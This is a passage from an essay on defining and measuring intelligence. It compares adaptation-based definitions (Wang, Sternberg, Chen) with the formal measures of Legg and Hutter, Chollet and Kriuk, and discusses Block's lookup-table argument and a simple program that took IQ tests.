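- **Real-time.** New orders can arrive at any moment, and a perfect route is worthless if working it out takes until evening. This condition excludes a program that waits for a problem, works on it for as long as necessary and then waits for the next.
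- **Open.** A customer may ask for something that no previous customer wanted, or a bridge may close. This condition excludes a system that accepts only the kinds of problem its designers prepared it for.

To adapt, in Wang's sense, a system must also use its past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to spend its limited resources. He describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A pocket calculator would get a few marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests, but it has no intelligence by Wang's definition because it has a complete procedure for every problem it faces.

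For Wang, intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but slowly enough for past experience to be informative. A fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and nothing works in a completely unpredictable one because experience is no guide.

He also says that adaptation is an attempt, not a result. A shopkeeper who orders extra umbrellas after three wet summers has adapted, even if the fourth summer is dry. This seems right for a single decision, since the shopkeeper can't be blamed for the weather. But Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in a reply to Wang, suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in the definition, and a tester has good reason to agree. Over many decisions, bad luck should even out. If a system's adjustments hardly ever help, the tester can't tell whether it is learning from experience or changing at random. In testing,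 then, adaptation has to mean change that leads to success in situations new to the system.

Wang has designed a reasoning system called NARS based on his definition of intelligence. Given the same task twice, NARS may take a different route and reach a different answer, because its experience has changed in between. A benchmark score would therefore describe such a system only at the time of the test. The benchmark would also add to the system's experience, so it could change the ability the tester wanted to measure.

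### Thermostats, gifted failures and bad surroundings

Gignac and Szodorai reject adaptation as a definition of intelligence partly because it is too broad. Their examples are skin that tans in the sun and birds that migrate partly by instinct. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, and a bacterium finds its way towards food, but neither seems intelligent.

Defining adaptation as adjustment within a lifetime excludes most of these cases. The thermostat turns the heating on and off, but the rule it follows never changes. If someone lights a fire next to it every evening, the rest of the house will go cold every evening, even after months of this. The bacterium's way of finding food and the instinctive part of a bird's migration are inherited. Tanning is harder to exclude, because it happens within a person's lifetime and in response to their experience. Wang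 can exclude it because skin does not use information about the past to predict anything, but this means that adjustment is not enough unless the system also learns.

Some people would rather count the simple cases as intelligent. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* reports that Binet himself wrote a short text on single-celled organisms and concluded that they were intelligent. If intelligence comes in degrees, counting the simple cases as slightly intelligent is not a serious problem.

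The opposite problem arises with someone who easily solves difficult new puzzles but loses one job after another and never opens a bill. This person seems intelligent, yet hasn't adapted well. One answer is to separate an ability from its use. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as maximal capacity, and cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. Someone who defines intelligence as adaptation can likewise say that the puzzle-solver could adjust to working life but is too bored or unhappy to try.

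Sternberg prefers to say that the puzzle-solver has one kind of intelligence and lacks another. In his research, practical intelligence correlated only very weakly with academic intelligence. He also points out that the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities requires significant limitations in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour for an intellectual disability. This example seems to count against him, though. The association needs two criteria because a person can do badly on only one, and it uses the word "intelligence" only for the first.

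People can also adjust to surroundings they would be better off without. A new manager at a company that dumps waste in the sea may soon learn which questions not to ask, and be promoted for it. Sternberg objects to calling this intelligent, but learning how the company works took intelligence, just as forging a banknote does, and we can condemn how people use an ability without denying that they have it.

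Sternberg (1984) distinguished three responses to an environment. Someone whose office is too noisy can get used to it (adapting), persuade colleagues to make their calls elsewhere (shaping) or find another job (selecting). In his account, people normally adapt, may try shaping if the environment doesn't suit their values, abilities or interests, and may look for a new environment if shaping fails. He used this distinction to address another complaint, that "adapting" sounds like giving in, when much of what impresses us about people is that they build houses and drain swamps. He later used it to explain why nobody considers cockroaches very intelligent, although they have existed for roughly 300 million years. They fit their environment superbly, but can do far less than people to change it or choose another.

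If putting up with the noise, stopping it and leaving can all be intelligent, then defining intelligence only as adaptation rules out hardly anything. The broader definition therefore needs a standard for doing these things well. In 1984 Sternberg's standard was the fit between the environment and the person's own values, abilities and interests, and by 2019 it was biological survival. An examiner can use a simpler standard, a goal that the test-taker knows in advance. The examiner also has to forbid some ways of shaping the environment, such as stealing the answer key, which changes the exam to suit the student.

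### How adaptation compares with other definitions

Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo compared six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adaptation to the environment, efficient learning and prediction. Chen judged them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used them in 1950 to decide what "probability" should mean. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday idea with a precise one, the replacement can only be more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. It should resemble the everyday idea and be exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. Resemblance can give way to fruitfulness, as when zoologists made the concept of fish more useful by leaving out whales, which everyday speech had once included.

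Chen finds the adaptation definition very simple and thinks testers can make it exact. It matches the ordinary idea of intelligence less well, because tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure) would count as highly intelligent, as would viruses that can infect several species. Chen also argues that adaptation concerns an environment that already exists, so the definition leaves out planning for the future, and that successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than intelligence itself. An overall score would require tests in every possible environment, and nobody could list them all.

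Some of these objections are weaker than others. The tardigrades and viruses owe their toughness and range to evolution, so they don't count against a definition based on learning within a lifetime. Planning isn't much of a problem either, because Sternberg's *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) explicitly includes anticipating future problems, and Wang sees adapting as largely a matter of using the past to predict the future. The objection that the list of environments is endless is sound, but it applies to any broad ability, and testers deal with it by taking a sample and allowing for error.

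Chen finds serious faults in the rival definitions too. IQ scores work well for comparing people, but an AI system's training data may have included the test's content. Rewards are difficult to compare, because a person may play a puzzle game for fun while a machine plays only for points. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition on efficiency of learning. If intelligence were efficiency of learning, it would decline as people grow up, since many studies find that children learn better than adults. If it were prediction, a weather-forecasting system would be intelligent.

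Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". This is similar to Wang's definition, since both involve predicting and then acting on the prediction. The main difference is that Wang requires the system to change with experience, while Chen requires it to benefit from its predictions.

Wang had applied the same four criteria seven years earlier and concluded that adaptation was the best definition. The criteria evidently don't settle the matter, and Wang had acknowledged that researchers decide subjectively how much weight to give each one. Someone who cares most about the word's ordinary meaning will be more troubled by the tardigrades than someone who wants a goal for building machines.

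### Adapting without survival at stake

Chen says that for a living thing, adapting means gaining an advantage in survival. An AI system has no stake in survival, so Chen suggests looking at whether it can do a wider range of things than it was trained to do. If a person and an AI system both learn to recognise faces in Japan and can then recognise faces in the United States, the Netherlands and Kenya, Chen would say that both have adapted.

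This test is easy to run, but it measures generalisation, because an AI system might recognise Kenyan faces correctly at the first attempt without changing. To measure adaptation, a tester would have to start where the system does badly and see whether it improves. Suppose two systems each recognise 60% of Kenyan faces at first. After fifty examples with corrections, one recognises 90% and the other still 60%. Chen's test would score them equally, although only the first has adapted.

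Gignac and Szodorai would accept success at a novel task as intelligence, even at the first attempt, whereas Wang requires behaviour that changes with experience. For example, a system whose training had prepared it for many situations, but which never learned from its mistakes afterwards, could do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

Whether a language model adapts depends partly on what one counts as the system. Chen writes that most AI agents learn only during training, and developers do usually leave a model's weights unchanged while people are using it. But the model's output depends on all the text in front of it, including its earlier mistakes and any corrections, so its behaviour can change a good deal during a single task. The harness may also let it save notes and read them later. The weights alone have Wang's "constant and invariant ability", but the weights together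 with the conversation and the notes do not.

A machine adapts if experience makes it better at reaching a goal someone has given it, in a situation new to it. Its survival need not be at stake. The tester must find out what the system has met before, as Gignac and Szodorai's definition also requires, and decide how much experience to allow, because a system that needs fifty corrections may end up recognising faces as well as one that needs fifty thousand.

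## Two formal definitions: success across environments and efficiency of learning

Researchers have turned both views of intelligence into formulas. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure how well a system does across every environment that a computer could simulate. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. Nobody can calculate either measure exactly, but writing a formula requires deciding things that a verbal definition can leave vague, such as how much credit a system deserves for abilities its makers built in.

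### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed definitions by psychologists, including Binet's and several others that mention adaptation, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it, such as a game, a maze or an exam. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to work out what earns a reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. "Universal Intelligence" gives the example of a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, the best guess may be two, and an intelligent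 player will notice this after a while and switch.

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually dwindle, and how fast they do so determines how much an agent can gain by exploring first and collecting larger rewards later.

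There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

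They measure simplicity by K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits have a huge K because no program much shorter than the string can print them. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K). This is also the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

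The universal intelligence of agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit.

If there are only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.7 in all three gets 0.7 × 0.875 = 0.6125, which is more than the specialist. But a generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets about 0.44, which is less. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others gets only 0.125.

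Real specialists usually score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe. The computer Deep Blue was superb in one environment, chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe. If they took 1,000 bits, the weight of chess would be about 1 divided by 10³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program does slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

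Averaging over environments also reduces the effect of luck. In another of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible person is saying yes every time, but the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Wang's shopkeeper with the unsold umbrellas was unlucky in the same way as the person who is shot. Environments like the stranger's take more bits to describe than ones where the pattern continues, so they count for less in the average, and the person who spots patterns scores higher overall.

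### Why nobody can calculate it

The measure is hard to calculate partly because there are infinitely many environments to try. The deeper difficulty is calculating K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will.

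Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it has no regularity at all. Nobody can check this completely, so statisticians run a finite set of tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence that names a fixed set of questions has the same flaw.

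A practical test could sample environments by generating random programs, running the agent in the environment each one describes, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter had also suggested working through the programs from shortest to longest. They warned that the tester would then have to reset the agent between environments, because otherwise it could memorise the test by learning the order of the list.

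Another option is to replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used such a measure to build the C-Test, a set of letter sequences, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder items reach 14. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but it only tests prediction, not action. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) addresses the same difficulty with a substitute called the g-index and calculates it for several well-known language models.

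### How the choice of machine changes the score

K depends on which reference machine the programs run on. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This hardly matters when measuring a long string, but K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Suppose that on another machine the three toy environments have K equal to 1, 4 and 5. The specialist still gets 0.5, but the generalist now gets 0.7 × 0.59375, or about 0.42, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

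Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect rankings, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that without some such restriction the effect has no limit. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives most of the weight to an environment that rewards only that agent's behaviour. The environment gives ordinary rewards as long as the player acts exactly as the agent would, and none after the first departure. On that machine, the agent scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ on its own machine, can score close to zero on another, because a suitable machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's opening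 move.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. In the best-known attempt, the physicist Markus Müller looked for a distribution over machines based on how easily each can imitate the others, and proved that none exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, even though Hutter helped invent the measure.

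Even people who agree on the machine might dispute the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. That seems right for practical purposes, because a good reason to try simple explanations first is not necessarily a reason to care more about success in simple environments. A hospital choosing a system to read scans cares how well it works for patients, even though describing a patient takes far more bits than describing a coin game.

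### Chollet's formula

Chollet thinks that performance, however broadly measured, shows skill rather than intelligence. He separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one game is a skill program. He attributes intelligence to the system, which is more intelligent the less prior knowledge and experience it needs to produce a skilled program.

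In his set-up, the system first practises a task and gets feedback. It then hands over a skill program, which faces test situations on its own. The system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

with these parts:

- θ is the level of skill at which the tester regards the task as solved, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that gets there half the time loses half the credit.
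- GD is generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the test goes beyond the practice.
- P stands for priors, the relevant information the system had before practising.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information it received while practising.

Chollet defines the last three with program lengths too. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when it already has y. Let S be the shortest program that reaches θ on the test, S′ the shortest program that would have handled the practice perfectly, and "start" the system before any practice. Then

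GD = K(S | S′, start) / K(S)

P = [K(S) − K(S | start)] / K(S)

E = Σ [K(S | system) − K(S | system, data)] / K(S)

where the sum in E runs over the steps of practice. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has both the original system and the simplest program that fits the practice. P is the share that the system had from the outset. E adds up how much each new piece of data could have told the system about the solution, given what it had absorbed by then. Irrelevant data adds nothing, so a system pays no penalty for noisy practice material, and large stores of irrelevant knowledge cost it almost nothing either.

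Suppose two systems learn a new card game and end up equally good at it. The shortest winning program is 10 units long, where a unit might be a thousand bits. Both systems begin with 4 units of relevant knowledge, such as the fact that high cards usually beat low ones. The practice games contain the other 6 units. The quick learner absorbs them the first time, so it needs 4 + 6 = 10 units in total. The slow learner has to go through the same information sixteen times. The formula counts it every time because it is still new to the slow learner, so the total is 4 + (16 × 6) = 100 units.

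P + E, divided by the 10 units in the solution, is 1 for the quick learner and 10 for the slow one. If GD is 0.5 for both and ω, θ and the probability of success are all 1, the quick learner scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 and the slow learner scores 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. They would score the same on a test of how well they play cards.

### When practice covers the test

If the practice games include every deal in the test, the simplest program that handles the practice perfectly also handles the test perfectly. GD is then 0 / 10 = 0 (strictly, a tiny constant remains). This makes the numerator zero, so the measured intelligence is zero whether the system needed 10 units or 100 and however high the tester sets θ. System B was in this position in the arithmetic exam. Its ninety right answers showed real skill at those hundred problems but, by Chollet's formula, no intelligence.

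GD can be zero even for a system that doesn't cheat. System A worked its answers out, but if it had practised on enough similar problems, the simplest program that solved them all would be ordinary arithmetic. That program also solves the exam, so GD would be zero for A too. Taken literally, the formula implies that this exam can't reveal intelligence in anyone who has had thorough practice.

Chollet admits that this part of the definition can seem counter-intuitive, since people usually expect the simplest program that fits the past to generalise best. In his example, a system sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. In Chollet's view, preparing for an uncertain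 future means keeping information that was not strictly needed to fit the past. He compares a system that keeps only the simplest program to a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible and is badly prepared for the rest of life.

The same definition has an awkward result at the other extreme. An astronomer might study old records of eclipses, find the simplest law that fits them all and use it to predict the next one. Most people would call that highly intelligent, but the law that fits the past also fits the test, so GD is zero. Legg and Hutter weight environments to reward such discoveries, so the astronomer would do well by their measure. Their formula and Chollet's therefore disagree about more than memorisation. Finding a simple pattern can be very hard, but GD measures only how far the answer lies from the pattern, not how hard the pattern was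 to find.

### Abilities that are built in and abilities that are learned

Suppose an engineer writes a program that plays well in all three toy environments from its first move and scores 0.7 in each. A second program starts with no knowledge of them, learns quickly and also scores 0.7 in each. Universal intelligence is 0.6125 for both. In Chollet's formula, the engineer's program scores zero because it contains the solution before it practises, so "Start" supplies everything and GD is zero. The learner's score depends on how much information it had to be given.

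Legg and Hutter defend their result by saying they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a huge table of precomputed answers, as long as it does well in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter show that an agent could do well on such a test by memorising what AIXI would do for a limited number of initial moves, because later rewards contribute very little. Nobody could compile that table, since no program can compute all of AIXI's choices, but an agent that had it would still score well under the definition.

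Learning still matters a lot to universal intelligence, because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by trying things, and a slow learner wastes turns. Legg and Hutter note that their measure therefore captures how quickly an agent learns from data. It leaves out where that ability came from and how much computing the agent uses. Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang that the definition should include limits on resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

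Chollet's formula also ignores computation. It counts only the information a system uses, so a system that needs a month in a data centre can score the same as one that needs a minute. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added. His definition is closer to Wang's than Legg and Hutter's is, but it still lacks the limit on resources that Wang thinks essential.

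An employer who wants to know what a machine can do in familiar conditions has no reason to mind that its makers built the ability in. Chollet's formula is more useful to an examiner who suspects that a system has seen the questions, because applying it requires finding out what the system knew at the start, what it saw in practice and how far the test goes beyond both.

### Counting what a system already knows

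Nobody can compute Chollet's quantities exactly, because they all depend on K, and they vary with the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. He concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. Nobody knows how many bits of a language model's training text are relevant to a given puzzle, and outsiders usually can't see the text.

There is also no agreed list of what to count. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world from priors about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes come before effects. He says a tester should control for the first but not the second, because knowing how to learn is part of the intelligence being tested. He admits that the line between them is subjective, and that the brain's machinery for navigation could fall on either side. Where the tester draws the line affects the score. If a tester counted the card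 players' 4 units of starting knowledge as learning ability and left GD unchanged, the quick learner's score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83, while the slow learner's would barely change.

In practice, Chollet recommends avoiding the sum by comparing only systems that start with similar priors, bringing them to the same level of skill on the same tasks and seeing which one needed less experience. The tester should list the priors that a test assumes. For comparisons with people, he proposes four kinds of knowledge that developmental psychologists believe infants are born with: an understanding that objects persist and don't pass through one another, an understanding that some objects are agents with goals, a basic sense of number, and a basic sense of geometry. He designed his ARC puzzles to need only these.

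That works for people, who share such a starting point. A language model has trained on billions of pages before it attempts its first puzzle, and nobody can remove that knowledge to make the comparison fair. Chollet himself says testers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Followed strictly, this rule would exclude most of the systems people want to compare.

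*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's formula, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet would not object much, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for building and testing machines.

### Whose tasks count

The average in Chollet's formula is taken over a scope, which is a chosen set of tasks, each assigned a value. He recommends tasks that matter to people, and argues that every intelligence has a limited range. Humans are excellent at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four or more, so even human intelligence, the standard example of general intelligence, is specialised. In his view, researchers have to specify which tasks a measure covers, and human tasks are the only ones they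 can currently define and assess.

Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted a measure with no bias towards any species or culture. They even questioned whether people would do especially well on it, since so much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses. But given Leike and Hutter's proofs, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice determines which environments matter. Chollet's values ω play the same role for tasks, but they are explicit, so a critic can object to a particular task.

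An openly human standard is still limited, because it can't be used to judge whether a machine is intelligent when the machine excels at something no person has ever needed to do, and that skill doesn't count towards the machine's score.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption in both formulas that intelligence can be expressed as one number. Like Legg and Hutter, they think a system is more generally intelligent the more kinds of goals it can achieve by using information, and the more kinds of environments it can do this in. But they see no non-arbitrary way to list or weight the goals and environments. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

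Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it does not. They expect AI to go on combining superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others, and sometimes to make errors that few humans would make. One of their examples is image recognition, where changes to a picture that no person can see may lead a system to misidentify it. Critics have taken this as proof that the system never learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that such systems respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't perceive, and point out that optical illusions fool people without making anyone doubt human intelligence. So neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

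A system that does better than another in every environment scores higher whatever the weights are, but no system does this across all the environments in Legg and Hutter's definition. Leike and Hutter proved that if two agents behave differently, each does better than the other in some environment, because there is always an environment that rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Comparisons that don't depend on the weights are therefore possible only within a limited set of tasks, which is another reason to name the set, as Chollet does.

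A better reply is that a single number loses little information when abilities are strongly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that the loss is large only to the extent that the correlations are weak. The correlations are fairly strong among people, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found strong agreement between benchmark rankings of AI models too. An overall score can therefore be a fair summary within either group, but it is much less informative for comparing a person with a machine, as in the pocket calculator example.

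### Charging for human help

Both formulas assume a finished system, but people do a lot of work to make an AI system succeed at a task. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) wants a measure that counts this work against the system. Developers must choose an architecture, a learning rate, a batch size and many other settings, called hyperparameters. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project has fifty or more, and sometimes several hundred, and complains that published results leave out the effort of finding good ones.

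Kriuk's adaptivity index is

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

where h is the number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a specialised system that people have tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance divided by the specialised system's, up to a maximum of 1. If the specialised system needs 50 settings and another needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the second system scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The specialised system itself scores zero, however good it is, because people did all the adapting.

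Kriuk applies the same reasoning to large language models. When a user has to rewrite the prompt, choose which documents to supply or retrain the model on new examples, the user is doing the adapting, so Kriuk classes most such models as narrow even though they can do many different things. An agent that picks its own tools and revises its own instructions would do better. The index accounts for advice that people give a system during a task, which Chollet's priors handle poorly because that advice was not part of the system at the start.

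Kriuk acknowledges an obvious weakness in the index. Developers can lower h by fixing settings once, during training, instead of for each task. People still make those decisions, but they are no longer included in the count. The count also treats trivial and crucial settings alike. A later version of the index in the same book adds weights to correct this, but people have to choose the weights too.

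The index also fails on memorised answers. System B needs no settings to recite its ninety answers, so h is zero. If a hand-tuned specialist also gets ninety, ρ is 1 and B's adaptivity index is 1, the highest possible. Kriuk's verbal definition would exclude B because it requires a system to reconfigure itself for the task in front of it. Kriuk says a system that absorbed all its tasks in training is "not adaptive; it is pretrained". But the formula has no term for reconfiguration, so a tester using it would still need to know what B had read before the exam.

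## Whether an answer stored in advance counts as intelligence

System B had stored the answers to ninety of the hundred problems on its exam, so an examiner could expose it by changing the numbers. No change of question would expose a system that had stored an answer to every question anyone could ask. People who define intelligence by performance seem bound to call that system intelligent, while people who define it as adaptation would say it merely has a vast memory. Tim Maudlin's table of stored answers is part of this argument, which the philosopher Ned Block had worked out in detail in 1981.

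### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block began by making the performance definition as strong as he could. Turing's game depends on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, only two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. Anyone who mentioned a father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

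Block therefore dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The system must also be able to cope with remarks the examiner could have typed but didn't. Block wrote "capacity" because a person who is paralysed or chooses to act stupid still has the capacity.

He then described a machine that meets this definition. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In some of them, everything one party types is sensible. A large team with enough money and time could in principle write all of those down, perhaps using the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the examiner types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When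 the examiner responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them.

The machine replies sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the examiner types. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up stored lines. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, and that the process producing them also matters.

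Block does not require machines to think as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then learned that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thinks it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing replies. He admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, but suggests it may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

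An obvious objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the case of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, which means the grandmasters are really playing each other. Most people would stop admiring Jones's chess on learning this, so ordinary usage already allows that good performance can be misleading.

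Defining intelligence as adaptation doesn't solve the problem, either. An examiner could invent a card game during the conversation, explain the rules and correct the machine's mistakes. The programmers would have included conversations in which Aunt Bertha plays badly at first and then improves, so the machine's play would improve too. Anyone reading the screen would think it was learning. Wang could still say that the machine's ability never changes, and Chollet that it held the solution before it practised, but they couldn't tell this from its behaviour and would need to know what was in the machine.

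### Could the table exist?

The machine would be impossible to build. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each of the examiner's fifty remarks, but that would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. The total would pass the number of atoms by the sixth remark.

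Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without knowing what life is, and he thinks an imaginary counterexample works just as well against a claim about what "intelligence" means. He also suggests making the machine smaller by having it use Basic English, which has 850 words, or imitate someone who is bored and barely listening. He accepts that these changes only postpone the explosion in size.

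His reply succeeds against anyone who claims to be stating what the word means, but it matters much less to someone who wants a definition for judging real systems. By Carnap's standards, a definition can be fruitful even if it gives the wrong answer about a machine nobody could build. Van der Maas and colleagues treat intelligence as a useful index of test results, so they would lose nothing by ignoring the table.

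Another reply is that a test of unknown length would defeat the machine, since its programmers have to know when to stop. Block points out that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A critic might support this by asking the machine about a noise outside the room. Block answers this sort of challenge by saying that the programmers could also catalogue sights and sounds, because an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of them. They could then build a robot that acted sensibly in every situation.

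A wider test can't expose a table that stores an answer to every possible question. But any table small enough to build will lack some answers, and an examiner can find those gaps with a wide enough test if they can ask questions the programmers did not expect.

### Compression

A real machine with Block's range of conversation would have to work with far less storage than his table, so it would need to use regularities. For example, a table of the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. A schoolchild who knows only the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can work out all of them, and can also add four-digit numbers, which are not in the table. Finding the regularity saves space and extends the ability to new cases.

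The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should therefore require sensible replies produced without such an explosion. Block thought this conceded his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition was unclear, because human brains may only postpone an explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it counts, a trimmed version of his table might qualify, and if it doesn't, people might not.

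Block is right that this is a concession, but it is a small one, because an engineer can measure how much storage a machine uses without any theory of thought. A program can also be compact because people have found all the regularities for it, so the storage condition is not enough on its own.

### A short program that took IQ tests

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes such a program, about 960 lines long, which used keywords to recognise the type of question. If it found a word such as "which" together with "sequence" and some numbers, it checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, by a constant multiple or in another common pattern, and then calculated the next one.

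The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. It did well on mathematics and patterns, and badly on general knowledge and language.

Sanghi and Dowe gave the program a good deal of help. They rewrote most of the questions before entering them, and where it could not handle a question with n options, they credited it with 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing. It could not yet attempt six of the nine common question types they listed, including matrices and odd-one-out. It still came close to the human average, which suggests that the tests were very repetitive.

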